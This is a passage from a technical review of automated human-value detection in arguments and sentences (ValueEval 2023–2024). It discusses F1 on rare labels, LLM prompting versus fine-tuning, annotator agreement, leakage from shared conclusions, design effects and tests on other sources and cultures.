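The four lowest-scoring categories are all rare, which partly explains their low F1 scores. If a program found 80% of the arguments that invoke a value and wrongly flagged 5% of those that don't, its precision would be 0.90 and its F1 0.85 for a value as common as "Universalism: concern". For a value as rare as "Hedonism", false alarms would outnumber correct finds by four to one and F1 would be 0.31, even though the program would be equally good at telling the two kinds of argument apart.

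Models also have fewer examples of rare values to learn from. The whole 2023 collection has only about 300 arguments labelled "Hedonism". Kiesel and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people may also have a more developed vocabulary for the values they mention often, which would make those values easier to spot.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. "Universalism: nature" applies to only 9% of the arguments and has the highest score, probably because words such as "species" and "pollution" signal it. "Universalism: objectivity" applies to 30%, but the winning system scored barely above the baseline on it, and BERT scored below the baseline. Kiesel and colleagues suspect a connection with Schwartz's reason for leaving this category out of his theory. A simpler possibility is that almost any argument can cite facts, so few words mark an appeal to objectivity in particular.

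The scores for rare categories are also unstable. "Hedonism" applies to roughly two dozen test arguments, so a few predictions can change its F1 a lot. Schroter and colleagues submitted two versions of their system with the same design but different cut-offs, one of them trained on slightly more data. Both scored 0.56 overall, but one scored 0.19 on "Humility" and the other 0.32. The last column of the table therefore somewhat overstates performance, especially on rare labels, because choosing the best of many submissions after the test favors lucky results.

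The choice of topics also affects the scores. Ten conclusions from the IBM dataset account for 1,266 of the 1,576 test arguments. If one of them provokes many appeals to politeness, the score for "Conformity: interpersonal" will largely measure how well a program handles that topic.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Large language models (LLMs) can label arguments without training examples, which would save a lot of annotation. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They gave the model the name and description of a value category, then the argument's conclusion, stance and premise, and asked whether the premise "resorts to" the category. They asked each question five times and took the majority answer.

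Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, below even the 1-baseline. Its precision was 0.16, while the average category applies to about 15% of the arguments, so its yes answers were hardly more likely to be right than random ones. A program that said yes to a random 23% of the questions would be expected to match its accuracy of 0.69.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the competition's training data, using the same prompt. Its score rose to 0.53, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.55. For the 54 single values, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.10 to 0.38. Since precision and recall both increased, the model had learned to identify which arguments had the labels, not just to assign labels more often.

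This result shows that Llama-2-7B needed training, but other LLMs may not. A stronger model may recognize without training that the whaling argument appeals to tradition. It would still have to guess how the annotators chose which values to label, because this prompt includes neither their question nor their instruction to choose only a few. Without examples, a model may list eight plausible values, most of which will be scored as errors. Low agreement with the labels can come from misreading the argument or from listing a different number of values than the annotators did. Precision and recall help distinguish these causes, because a model that understands the argument but lists too many values should have high recall.

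### Single sentences from news and manifestos

The 2024 competition, ValueEval'24, switched to the ValuesML collection. Programs now had to find values in a single sentence, without a premise, conclusion or stance. The best official entry for English scored about 0.28, according to Yeste and Rosso's 2026 study of the same data.

That is lower than 0.56, but the 1-baseline also scores lower here. "Security: societal", one of the more common values, applies to 8–9% of the sentences. The 1-baseline would score no more than about 0.17 on it, and less on rarer values.

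Yeste and Rosso trained their models on 44,758 sentences and tested them on 14,569. They merged the "attained" and "constrained" labels, so a model only had to say whether a value was present. Everything had to run on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Their main model was DeBERTa-base, a smaller relative of the model in the 2023 winner. These are their main results:

| System | Macro F1 |
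|---|---|
| DeBERTa, cut-off of 0.5 | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa, tuned cut-off | 0.315 |
| The same, plus the two previous sentences and their labels | 0.317 |
| The same, plus counts of psychologically relevant words | 0.320 |
| DeBERTa with a filter for sentences that contain any value | 0.302 |
| Three DeBERTa models combined | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B (an LLM), prompted with 20 examples, plus a filter | 0.238 |
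| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 0.236 |
| Two versions of Gemma 2 9B combined | 0.277 |

The most reliable gain came from lowering the probability cut-off for assigning a value from 0.5 to about 0.3, which requires no retraining. At 0.5, a model assigns a value only if it estimates that the value is more likely present than not. If a value occurs in only 3% of sentences, even strong evidence may raise its probability to just 35%, and the model will not assign it. Yeste and Rosso trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the lower cut-off helped every time. It also helped RoBERTa, whose score rose from 0.267 to 0.309. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better models may come from a better cut-off.

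**Context.** Giving the model the two previous sentences raised its score by only 0.002, which is within the variation between training runs. This is weak evidence that context doesn't help, because the model was trained with the correct labels of those sentences but tested with predicted labels, which were often wrong. Yeste and Rosso attribute some of the remaining errors to sentences that readers can only interpret in context. Topic information and word counts also made no clear difference. Yeste and Rosso suggest that word counts help most with values that have a distinctive vocabulary, such as "Universalism: nature", and the model already finds those.

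**Filters.** Yeste and Rosso tested a filter that first detects whether a sentence contains any value, so that the model looks for particular values only in sentences that pass. The detector reached an F1 of 0.73, and they conclude that one can reliably detect the presence of values. However, about 51% of the test sentences contain a value, so labeling every sentence as containing one would already score 0.67. With the same word features, adding the filter lowered the model's final score from 0.316 to 0.302. Filtering can only remove labels, so the next step can't recover the values in a sentence the filter rejects.

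**Schwartz's hierarchy.** *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested a similar idea with the broad regions of the circle. For instance, a program might first predict whether a sentence is about growth or self-protection, then look only for values in that region. Models could learn the regions to some extent. Growth and self-protection were the easiest pair, with a macro F1 of 0.58. (Always saying yes would probably score around 0.4, since each sentence with a value must belong to at least one of the two.) But using the regions as a strict filter didn't consistently improve the prediction of single values. Tuning the cut-off was again more useful and raised the score for personal and social focus from 0.41 to 0.57.

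Schwartz's circle is more useful for understanding the errors. In their study of single sentences, Yeste and Rosso found that many mistakes were confusions between related values, such as benevolence and universalism, "Security: societal" and "Conformity: rules", or the two kinds of power. Macro F1 counts these as fully wrong. Yeste and Rosso suggest that a score that penalises distant confusions more heavily might better reflect how serious the mistakes are. This makes sense if Schwartz is right that neighbouring values blend into each other. But such a score would not help someone who needs to distinguish loyalty to one's own group (benevolence) from concern for everyone (universalism), and political disputes are often about that distinction.

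**Small LLMs.** Yeste and Rosso compared four LLMs from 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The wording of the prompt greatly affected their scores. Ministral 8B scored between 0.087 and 0.177 on the validation data across four prompt styles. Adding a short definition of each value worked best for three of the four models.

Adding examples to the prompt helped little. With definitions in the prompt, Gemma scored 0.215 without examples, 0.204 with one and 0.225 with twenty. Ministral did better with no examples than with twenty. Gemma still scored well below DeBERTa after fine-tuning. In the hierarchy study, however, combining DeBERTa with an LLM sometimes worked better than using either alone.

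These results favour small fine-tuned models over small LLMs when computing power is scarce. They are poor evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which are far larger and more capable. Yeste and Rosso left out even GPT-4-class models because they wanted systems that most academics could run, and they compressed the LLMs they did test to fit on the graphics card. They also cite EAVIT, a pipeline that uses LLMs to score values. Its developers report strong results on several benchmarks. A fair test of a frontier model would use the same test sentences, give it the annotation guidelines and many examples, and tune how readily it assigns a label.

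### Why annotator disagreement is not a simple ceiling

There are two problems with assuming that a program can't agree with the labels more than people agree with each other, and that the scores are therefore close to the best possible.

First, agreement and F1 are on different scales. Suppose that two annotators each say yes to a share $p$ of the arguments, and that we score one of them as if the other's answers were the correct labels. Their F1 is then approximately

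$$F_1 \approx \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p.$$

This gives about 0.53 for the 2022 collection, which has an alpha of 0.49 and a yes rate of around 8%, and about 0.45 for the arguments that the researchers added in 2023, which have an alpha of 0.41. The best model score for the same 54 values is 0.38, from the fine-tuned Llama. So models probably still agree with the labels on single values less than one annotator agrees with another. The same comparison isn't possible for the 20 categories, because the agreement figures are for single values.

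Second, a program can do better than an individual annotator. If three annotators each give the right answer 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, any given pair will agree 82% of the time, but the majority will be right 97% of the time. A program that always gave the right answer would therefore match the majority much more often than two annotators match each other.

Random errors in the labels limit a model's score because no model can predict them, but mistakes that annotators share don't. If most American annotators misread a Chinese argument in the same way, a model can learn the misreading and be marked correct. So a model can score above human agreement, and such a score wouldn't prove that the labels are right.

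A more useful comparison would leave out each annotator in turn, combine the others' labels, and score both the left-out annotator and the program against the result. This would show whether the program is as good as one more annotator.

### Which uses can tolerate these errors

Whether an F1 of 0.56 is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the predictions.

Search tolerates labeling errors better than other uses, because someone looking for arguments that appeal to tradition can ignore the wrong results. They can also choose between a short, reliable list and a longer one with more errors. Kiesel and colleagues tried this by combining the best submissions of the top five teams in 2023. When they accepted a label if any of the five had predicted it, they found 74% of the true labels. When they required all five to agree, they found 44%. F1 stayed about the same, which implies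 that precision rose from roughly 45% to more than 75%. That would be enough for a useful search tool, as long as users don't assume that it finds everything.

Trends over a large corpus are a harder case. At the winning system's average precision and recall, it finds 62% of the arguments that invoke a category and wrongly flags about 10.5% of the rest. If the true share of arguments that invoke the category is $p$, the system will report

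$$0.62\,p + 0.105\,(1-p) = 0.105 + 0.515\,p.$$

A true share of 15% appears as 18%, and a true share of 25% appears as 23%, so the measured change is in the right direction but only about half as large as the true one. A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true shares. Using more text makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the distortion.

This only works if the error rates are the same across the texts being compared. If a program has learned to associate the word "forest" with "Universalism: nature", a newspaper that reports on the timber trade will seem to contain more arguments based on that value than it does. Error rates also vary between kinds of text, and the winning system scored lower on religious and newspaper arguments than on the main test. Researchers who compare two newspapers or two decades should therefore label a random sample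 from each by hand and estimate the error rates separately.

Measured trends in rare values are especially unreliable. The imaginary program from earlier, which finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, would flag 6.1% of arguments for a value that occurs in 1.5% of them. If the true share doubled to 3%, the flagged share would rise only to 7.3%, and a slight change in the rate of false alarms could easily hide that increase.

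The case for using models to track trends in values is weaker when they label single sentences. Yeste and Rosso's hierarchy study proposes using value detection to monitor political campaigns and to check which values LLMs emphasise in their output. Both uses compare many texts, so errors need not rule them out. But with a macro F1 of around 0.33, hand-labelled samples are more necessary, and it would be sensible to start with the values that models detect best.

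The predictions are not accurate enough to rely on for individual arguments. The winning system made 20 yes-or-no decisions per argument and got 87% of them right. That leaves an average of 2.6 wrong decisions per argument, and a typical argument has only about three labels. A moderator who removed a comment because of its predicted values, or a teacher who graded an essay on them, would often be acting on a mistake.

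Errors are a more serious problem when a program judges a person rather than a single text. In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues listed personality profiling among the possible applications and warned that analysing values could lead to the exclusion of people. Errors often won't cancel out over many texts by the same author, because people return to the same topics and phrases. If a program mislabels a phrase that someone uses often, it will repeat the mistake each time, and the profile will look more certain as the texts accumulate.

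## Testing on conclusions the model has not seen

A program that labels arguments about whaling correctly may have learned to recognise an appeal to nature, or only that arguments about whaling usually carry the label "Universalism: nature", which is no help with other topics. A test can't distinguish these possibilities if the program has already trained on other arguments about whaling. The significance of the scores in the previous section therefore depends on how the researchers divided their data between training and testing.

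### What leaks when arguments share a conclusion

The simplest way to divide a collection is a split by example, which assigns each argument to the training or test set at random. The IBM part of the 2023 collection has about 104 arguments for each of its 71 conclusions. If a random fifth of the arguments were set aside for testing, a typical test argument would share its conclusion with more than 80 training arguments. People who argue about the same topic tend to make the same few points in similar words, so some test arguments would be near-paraphrases of labeled training arguments.

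Hiding the conclusion from the program wouldn't solve this, because the premise alone can reveal the topic. The premise of the whaling argument, for example, mentions whaling.

A split by conclusion keeps all arguments about one conclusion in the same set. To see how much difference this can make, suppose there are ten conclusions with 100 arguments each, and a model must predict which arguments have the label "Universalism: nature". The label applies to 80 of the arguments about a ban on whaling, 80 of those about a tax on plastic, and 5 of those about each of the other eight conclusions. In total, 200 of the 1,000 arguments have the label, a base rate of 20%.

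Now take a predictor that never reads a premise. It looks up the conclusion in the training data and says yes if most of the training arguments about it carry the label. A split by example puts 20 arguments per conclusion in the test set. The predictor says yes to all 40 test arguments about whaling and plastic and is right about 32 of them. It says no to the other 160 and misses 8 appeals to nature. Precision and recall are both 32/40, so

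$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.80}{0.80 + 0.80} = 0.80.$$

Under a split by conclusion, the predictor has nothing to look up, because the test conclusions don't occur in the training data. All it has left is the base rate. The best it can do for its F1 is to say yes to everything, as the 1-baseline does. If each conclusion takes a turn in the test set and the researcher adds up the results, precision is 0.20 and recall is 1, which gives

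$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.20 \times 1}{0.20 + 1} \approx 0.33.$$

A score of 0.80 would have looked like excellent value detection, even though the predictor does not detect values. A program that did detect appeals to nature in the premises would score about the same on both splits.

The example makes the split by conclusion look a little more effective than it is, because a language model, unlike a lookup table, can generalise. If the training data include whaling and the test data include shark fishing, a language model may guess "Universalism: nature" because the topics are similar, again without considering the premise. A split by conclusion prevents a program from scoring well by remembering particular conclusions, but the program can still gain points by guessing from the general subject.

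### How the researchers divided the two collections

Both value collections are split by conclusion. In 2022, to test whether classifiers generalise to unseen conclusions, Kiesel and colleagues trained theirs on arguments about 60 American conclusions, validated them on 4 and tested them on 7. They chose the conclusions so that the three sets held roughly 85%, 5% and 10% of the arguments.

Kiesel and colleagues also acknowledge that the values have different frequencies in the three sets, a drawback they considered acceptable. Such differences are hard to avoid with seven test conclusions, since a single one about religion or the environment can change the frequency of several values. One value, "be neat and tidy", did not occur in the test set, so the researchers had to leave it out of the evaluation. Different frequencies also make F1 scores harder to compare between the sets.

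The main part of the 2023 collection has 332 conclusions for training, 157 for validation and 106 for testing. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept each conclusion within one set to prevent leakage from similar arguments. They also dropped 651 arguments from the 2022 collection because their conclusions appear in the new test set. The labels of those arguments were already public, so a team that added the entire 2022 collection to its training data would have trained on conclusions from the test set.

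The sets differed less in their value categories this time. In their report on the competition, Kiesel and colleagues describe the distribution of value categories as very similar across the main training, validation and test sets, though an average category applies to about 17% of the validation arguments and 15% of the test arguments.

Because of these splits, the main scores in the previous section do not come from remembered conclusions. A lookup table of conclusions would score no higher than the 1-baseline's 0.26 on the competition's test set, whereas BERT scored 0.42 and the winning system 0.56. Both must have learned something that also applies to new conclusions. That could be how people appeal to values or which subjects tend to raise which values. The competition can't show how much each contributes, because all 37 teams that described their systems gave them the premise. Of these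 teams, 25 also gave their systems the conclusion, but none entered a system that used only the conclusion.

Some subjects probably also appear in both the training set and the test set. The European consultation platform supplied 431 conclusions, and about 16% of its arguments appeal to protecting the environment, so several of its proposals are likely to concern the climate or pollution. If one of these proposals is in the training set and another is in the test set, they count as different conclusions, although a program could treat them as nearly the same topic.

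### Ten topics behind most of the test

A total of 106 test conclusions sounds like plenty, but the arguments are spread very unevenly among them.

| Source | Test conclusions | Test arguments | Arguments per conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM dataset | 10 | 1,266 | 127 |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | 80 | 227 | 2.8 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | 16 | 83 | 5.2 |

If a program does badly on one of the ten IBM conclusions, it will probably get many of the roughly 127 arguments about it wrong for the same reason, so those arguments aren't independent evidence.

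Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one village, and they measure it with the design effect. Let $m$ be the number of arguments per conclusion and $\rho$ the correlation between the results for two arguments with the same conclusion, where a result might be whether the program labelled the argument correctly. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over one conclusion has the variance

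$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If the arguments were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of arguments by it gives the number of independent arguments that would be equally informative. With $m$ = 126.6 and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 125.6 × 0.1 ≈ 13.6, so the 1,266 arguments are about as informative as 93 independent ones.

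The papers on these collections don't report $\rho$, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,266 |
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 93 |
| 0.3 | 38.7 | 33 |
| 1 | 126.6 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of arguments. If a program makes the right decision about one category for 87% of the arguments, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 percentage points with 1,266 independent arguments and about ±7 with 93. The margin-of-error formula doesn't apply exactly to F1, which is a ratio of several counts, but F1 also becomes less certain when there are fewer independent arguments.

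At the same $\rho$, the 310 arguments from the two smaller sources give as much precision as about 250 independent ones, which is more than the 1,266 arguments from the IBM dataset give. However, the competition's score weights every argument equally, so the ten large topics still dominate it. A score on the whole test set of 1,576 arguments is therefore only as precise as one from about 140 independent arguments. For the 2022 test, which had 503 arguments on seven conclusions, the equivalent is about 62.

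The scores for single categories may be even less certain. Roughly 140 test arguments are labeled "Universalism: nature", the category on which the winning system scored best. If most of them come from two or three conclusions, that score is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new environmental dispute.

### The winning team's own test

The most direct way to measure the leak would be to train the same model under both splits and compare the scores, but neither Kiesel and colleagues nor Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report doing this. The nearest substitute comes from Schroter and colleagues, who won the competition. They used an internal test set of 500 arguments to choose which systems to submit, and after the competition they published the internal scores beside the official ones.

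| System | Internal test | Official test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning system, 12 models | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.038 |
| 6 models, training stopped at the highest F1 | 0.596 | 0.555 | 0.041 |
| 3 DeBERTa models | 0.589 | 0.566 | 0.023 |
| 1 DeBERTa model | 0.565 | 0.554 | 0.011 |

All four systems scored higher on the internal test than on the official test, which had new conclusions. The conclusions in the internal test had probably appeared in the training data. Schroter and colleagues don't say how they chose the 500 arguments for the internal test, but they drew their validation sets at random from the data the organisers supplied. If they did the same here, nearly all of the IBM arguments in the internal test would have shared a conclusion with training arguments. The differences between the two scores would then show roughly how much familiar conclusions help.

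The difference between the internal and official scores could have other causes, though. The team used the internal test to select its systems, and the top system in such a selection has usually been a little lucky. This could explain why the difference is larger for bigger combinations of models. Going from one model to twelve raised the internal score by 0.034 but the official score by only 0.007. A leak could produce the same pattern if combining models mostly improved performance on familiar topics, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. The two tests also contain different arguments, and both scores are uncertain enough for a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 to arise by chance.

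There is some evidence that the official test conclusions were no harder than another set of new conclusions, at least for two models. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested BERT and a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both the validation set and the test set, which share no conclusions with the training set or with each other. BERT scored 0.41 on validation and 0.42 on the test, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.51 and 0.53.

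The official test topics were also not entirely new to the winning system. Its RoBERTa models had first been trained on the text of the IBM dataset, without value labels, and that dataset covers all 71 topics, including the ten in the test. This may have helped a little on the official test, in which case the differences in the table understate the effect of a truly new topic. The team's single DeBERTa model did not have this extra training and still scored 0.55, so the effect on the official score can't have been large.

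The comparison is consistent with a leak that raised F1 by a few hundredths, but also with no leak. It provides no evidence that the winning system depended mainly on conclusions it had already seen.

### What happened in argument mining

Researchers have compared the two splits directly for argument mining, a related task in which a system detects arguments in text. They call a test in-topic if the training and test data share topics, and cross-topic if they don't. *TACAM* (2019), which presents an argument-mining system, describes the cross-topic test as harder but more relevant in practice, because nobody can expect the training data to cover every topic that users will search for.

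In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018), Stab, Miller and Gurevych collected 25,492 sentences from web pages on eight topics, including nuclear energy and school uniforms. Crowdworkers marked whether each sentence gave a reason for or against the topic. For the in-topic test, the researchers trained models on 80% of the sentences about a topic and tested them on the other 20%. For the cross-topic test, they kept the same test sentences but trained on the other seven topics. They ran every test ten times from different random starting points.

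The table shows the results for their simplest neural network, a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and for a version that also compares each word with the topic. Precision and recall refer to the sentences that contain an argument.

| Network | Test | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | In-topic | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| BiLSTM | Cross-topic | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
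| BiLSTM with topic comparison | In-topic | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM with topic comparison | Cross-topic | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The four neural networks in the study scored 0.108 lower on average when the topic was new, even though they had trained on data from seven topics instead of one. The test sentences were identical, so harder test material can't explain the drop.

The networks marked fewer sentences as arguments on new topics. The best one marked 1,515, compared with 2,662 in the in-topic test, and a larger share of those it marked were correct. Stab and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned some properties that arguments share across topics. The best network gave a lot of weight to words such as "fair", "wrong" and "undermine", which could appear in an argument about almost anything. It often missed arguments that depend on knowing how a topic connects to other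 matters. For example, it did not link cloning to waiting lists for organ donation, or nuclear energy to the working conditions in uranium mines.

When the researchers added sentences about the test topic to the training data, recall rose and precision fell. They think the networks came to rely more on the topic and less on general signs of an argument. Models that detect values could easily come to rely on topic in the same way, because the word "species" is an easier clue to "Universalism: nature" than the reasoning in a premise.

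The drop in score also varied greatly between topics. The plain BiLSTM fell from 0.79 to 0.44 on the minimum wage but improved slightly on cloning and the death penalty. Testing only on cloning would have revealed no problem with new topics. Scores on the value collections could be misleading in the same way, because they depend so much on ten conclusions.

These results don't transfer directly to value labels. Detecting an argument is a different task from identifying the values it invokes, and the networks of 2018 lacked the broad knowledge that later language models acquire in pretraining. A model pretrained on text about uranium mines might make the connection that the BiLSTM missed. *Dive into the Chasm* (2024), which studies pretrained models, finds that the difference between in-topic and cross-topic results varies from model to model. It also suggests that new vocabulary is only part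 of the difficulty. In one of its tasks, finding names in text, 40.2% of the test items were new to the model in the cross-topic test, compared with 34.9% in the in-topic test.

Pretraining has not eliminated the problem, however. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) reviews datasets from 2008 to 2024 and tests whether models trained on one can handle others. According to its subtitle, state-of-the-art models "learn datasets, not arguments". The paper cites an earlier suspicion that BERT learns shortcuts that only work when the training and test data have similar topics and structure. Testing on another dataset is harder than testing on new conclusions alone, because the style and the definition of an argument may also change.

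### When it is fair to rely on the topic

One could object that a value detector should use the topic, because people who argue about whaling appeal to nature more often than people who argue about school uniforms. Human readers use this knowledge to interpret unclear premises. Kiesel and colleagues similarly suggested in 2022 that the conclusion might help a model as context for the premise.

This objection is partly right. If a city council runs a yearly consultation on the same 20 questions and wants to label the new answers with a program trained on the old ones, the questions will be ones the program was trained on. A split by example, or better still by year, is then the appropriate test, and a split by conclusion would understate the program's performance. For a search engine or a study of political debate over several decades, new topics will keep appearing, so a split by conclusion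 is the fairer test.

But relying on the topic is a problem even when the topics are familiar. Value labels are appealing mainly because they might show how the two sides of a dispute differ. A program that uses only the topic would label both the argument about endangered species and the one about whaling cultures "Universalism: nature". Only the first label would be correct, and the two sides would appear to share their values. In the invented example, the lookup table scored 0.80 but could not distinguish between arguments with the same conclusion.

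So using the topic is legitimate as long as the program also uses the premise. Researchers can check this by comparing arguments that share a conclusion. For a conclusion about whaling, they could take many pairs of arguments, one labelled "Universalism: nature" and one not, and count how often the program gives the labelled argument a higher score for that value. A program that uses only the conclusion would score both the same, so it could do no better than the 50% that guessing achieves. The result also wouldn't depend on how common the value is for that topic, so it is easier to compare across topics than F1.

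### Better tests

A test set of a given size provides more information if it covers more conclusions with fewer arguments on each. If the 1,266 IBM test arguments had covered 127 conclusions with about ten arguments each, the design effect at a $\rho$ of 0.1 would have been 1.9 instead of 13.6, making them equivalent to about 670 independent arguments instead of 93, with no extra labelling. Finding the conclusions would have taken more work, since the IBM dataset only has 71 topics. The European part of the 2023 collection shows that finding more conclusions is possible, but the researchers had to extract them from users' proposals by hand.

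Training on more topics also seems to produce slightly better models. In *Diversity Over Size*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022) compared two argument-mining training sets of 17,280 sentences each. The older collection, from Stab and colleagues, had five topics with about 3,500 sentences each, and the new one had 120 topics with 144 sentences each. They trained the same model on each set to classify sentences as supporting arguments, opposing arguments or non-arguments. On test topics from the older collection, the model trained on 120 topics scored 0.72 and the one trained on five scored 0.70. On test topics from the new collection, the scores were 0.66 and 0.63.

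These gains are modest, and the older collection had only two test topics. The study shows more clearly that a model gains little from more sentences on the same topics. With 16 sentences on each of the 120 topics, it reached 95% of its best score. Schiller and colleagues recommend up to 160 topics, with between a low double-digit number and 100 sentences on each. The IBM part of the 2023 training set has 46 conclusions with about 99 arguments each, so it is near the top of the recommended range for arguments per topic but has far fewer than 160 topics. Their advice is about finding arguments, though, and detecting rare values may require more examples.

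Researchers could train the same model twice, once on whole arguments and once on conclusions alone. Under a split by conclusion, the second model's score would measure how well a model can do by guessing from the subject, and the difference between the two scores would measure what the premise adds. If the full model scored 0.56 and the conclusion-only model 0.50, most of the full model's apparent skill would come from knowing what the dispute is about. If the conclusion-only model scored 0.30, the full model would have to be getting most of its information from the premise. Premises also reveal the topic, so the comparison within each conclusion would still be useful.

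Validation sets, like the final test, should use conclusions that are absent from the training data. Schroter and colleagues used random validation sets to decide when to stop training, and random samples can favour a model that is good at familiar topics. A model may also be less confident about new topics, as the networks in the argument-mining study seem to have been, and then a cut-off for assigning labels that was chosen on familiar topics will be too high. The winning system shows no obvious sign of this, since its recall on the official test was higher than its precision, but choosing the cut-off on separate conclusions would still be safer.

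A score from any single set of ten large test topics depends partly on which topics were chosen. With the labels now public, researchers could divide the 71 IBM conclusions into five groups of about 14 and train five times, testing on a different group each time. Combining the results would also reduce the effect of differences in value frequency between test sets, a drawback that Kiesel and colleagues accepted in 2022. Repeating the procedure with new groups would show how much the score depends on the grouping. For the European proposals, it would make sense to put all proposals about one subject, such as migration, in the same group.

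The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty. It draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores give an interval. Here the program should draw whole conclusions, each with all of its arguments. Drawing single arguments would treat the 127 on one topic as independent and make the interval much too narrow. Even with whole conclusions, the interval is rough when ten conclusions dominate the test, since some rounds will include one of them three times and leave out several others. When comparing two systems, researchers should score both on the same draws, so that an unusually hard topic affects both alike.

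This also limits what we can conclude from the 2022 significance test. Kiesel and colleagues compared BERT with the 1-baseline on individual values, treating the 53 values as the observations. The test shows that BERT's lead was consistent across values on the seven conclusions they had chosen. Testing whether the lead would hold on another seven would require comparing the systems conclusion by conclusion, and seven comparisons can only support a rough answer.

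## Testing on other sources, cultures and genres

Splitting the data by conclusion gives the test arguments new topics but often changes little else. Most of the competition's test arguments come from the same IBM dataset as most of the training data, so crowdworkers wrote both for the same task and in much the same style. Anyone who wants to analyse newspapers, sermons or a foreign discussion site also needs to know how accurate the predictions remain when the source changes.

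### African, Chinese and Indian arguments

Kiesel and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022. They took the classifiers they had trained on US arguments and applied them, without further training, to the 50 African, 100 Chinese and 100 Indian arguments. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Labels to predict | System | African | Chinese | Indian | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 single values | BERT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
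| 54 single values | SVM | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 54 single values | 1-baseline | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 20 value categories | BERT | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 20 value categories | SVM | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 20 value categories | 1-baseline | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

On single values, BERT did slightly worse on the African and Chinese arguments than on the American ones, and better on the Indian ones. On the 20 categories, it did better on all three non-American sets, even though the baseline did worse there. Kiesel and colleagues suspect that the Indian arguments were easy because bloggers had edited them for clarity. They see the results as first evidence that a list of values meant for all cultures can lead to robust classifiers, but say that building them will take more data.

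Each score averages only over the labels that occur in its part of the data, so the scores don't all cover the same labels. The African arguments lack four of the 20 categories, including "Stimulation" and "Hedonism", which are hard for models to detect, and "Universalism: nature", which is easy. The African average could therefore be slightly too high or too low for a fair comparison. It is also very uncertain, because seven of the 33 values in these arguments occur in only one argument each, so BERT's recall on each of those seven can only be 0 or 1.

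### Sermons and newspaper editorials

The 2023 competition had two extra tests, one with 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha and one with 80 from New York Times editorials. The teams had no training data from either source. The table combines the official results with scores that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues and Schroter and colleagues published for other systems. The Hitachi team did best on the Times test, and its row gives its best score on each test.

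| System | Main test | Nahj al-Balagha | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-baseline | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Hitachi | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Winning system, 12 models | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Winning team's variant with logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 DeBERTa models (after the competition) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
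| 1 DeBERTa model (after the competition) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Every system did worse on both new sources. The best official scores were 0.56 on the main test, 0.40 on the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.34 on the Times, each from a different system. The winning team also had the best system on the Nahj al-Balagha, but that system assigned labels using a separate logistic regression for each category instead of a single cut-off.

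The models had less trouble with the 100 Chinese arguments from Zhihu. BERT scored 0.39 on them and the fine-tuned Llama 0.43. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also report 0.51 for the winning system, but that score may be too high because the winning team trained on validation data, which includes the Chinese arguments.

### How much of the drop comes from rarer labels

The 1-baseline's score also roughly halved on the two new sources, which means the labels are rarer there. Kiesel and colleagues report that around 90% of the main arguments have more than one value category, compared with 41% of the Times arguments and 33% of those from the Nahj al-Balagha. Arguments average about three categories in the main test and about 1.4 in each of the other two.

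The winning system's error rates on the main test show how large a drop to expect from this alone. It found 62% of the labels there and wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the arguments that lacked a given category. If those rates stayed the same and a share $p$ of arguments invoked the category, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.62\,p}{0.62\,p + 0.105\,(1-p)}.$$

In the Nahj al-Balagha, $p$ averages 0.07, which gives an expected precision of 0.31 and an expected F1 of 0.41. The system scored an F1 of 0.34, so rarer labels could account for about two thirds of its drop from 0.56. For the Times, $p$ averages 0.08 and the expected F1 is 0.44, but the system scored 0.25, so rarer labels explain only about 40% of the drop. These figures are rough because they treat every category as the average one.

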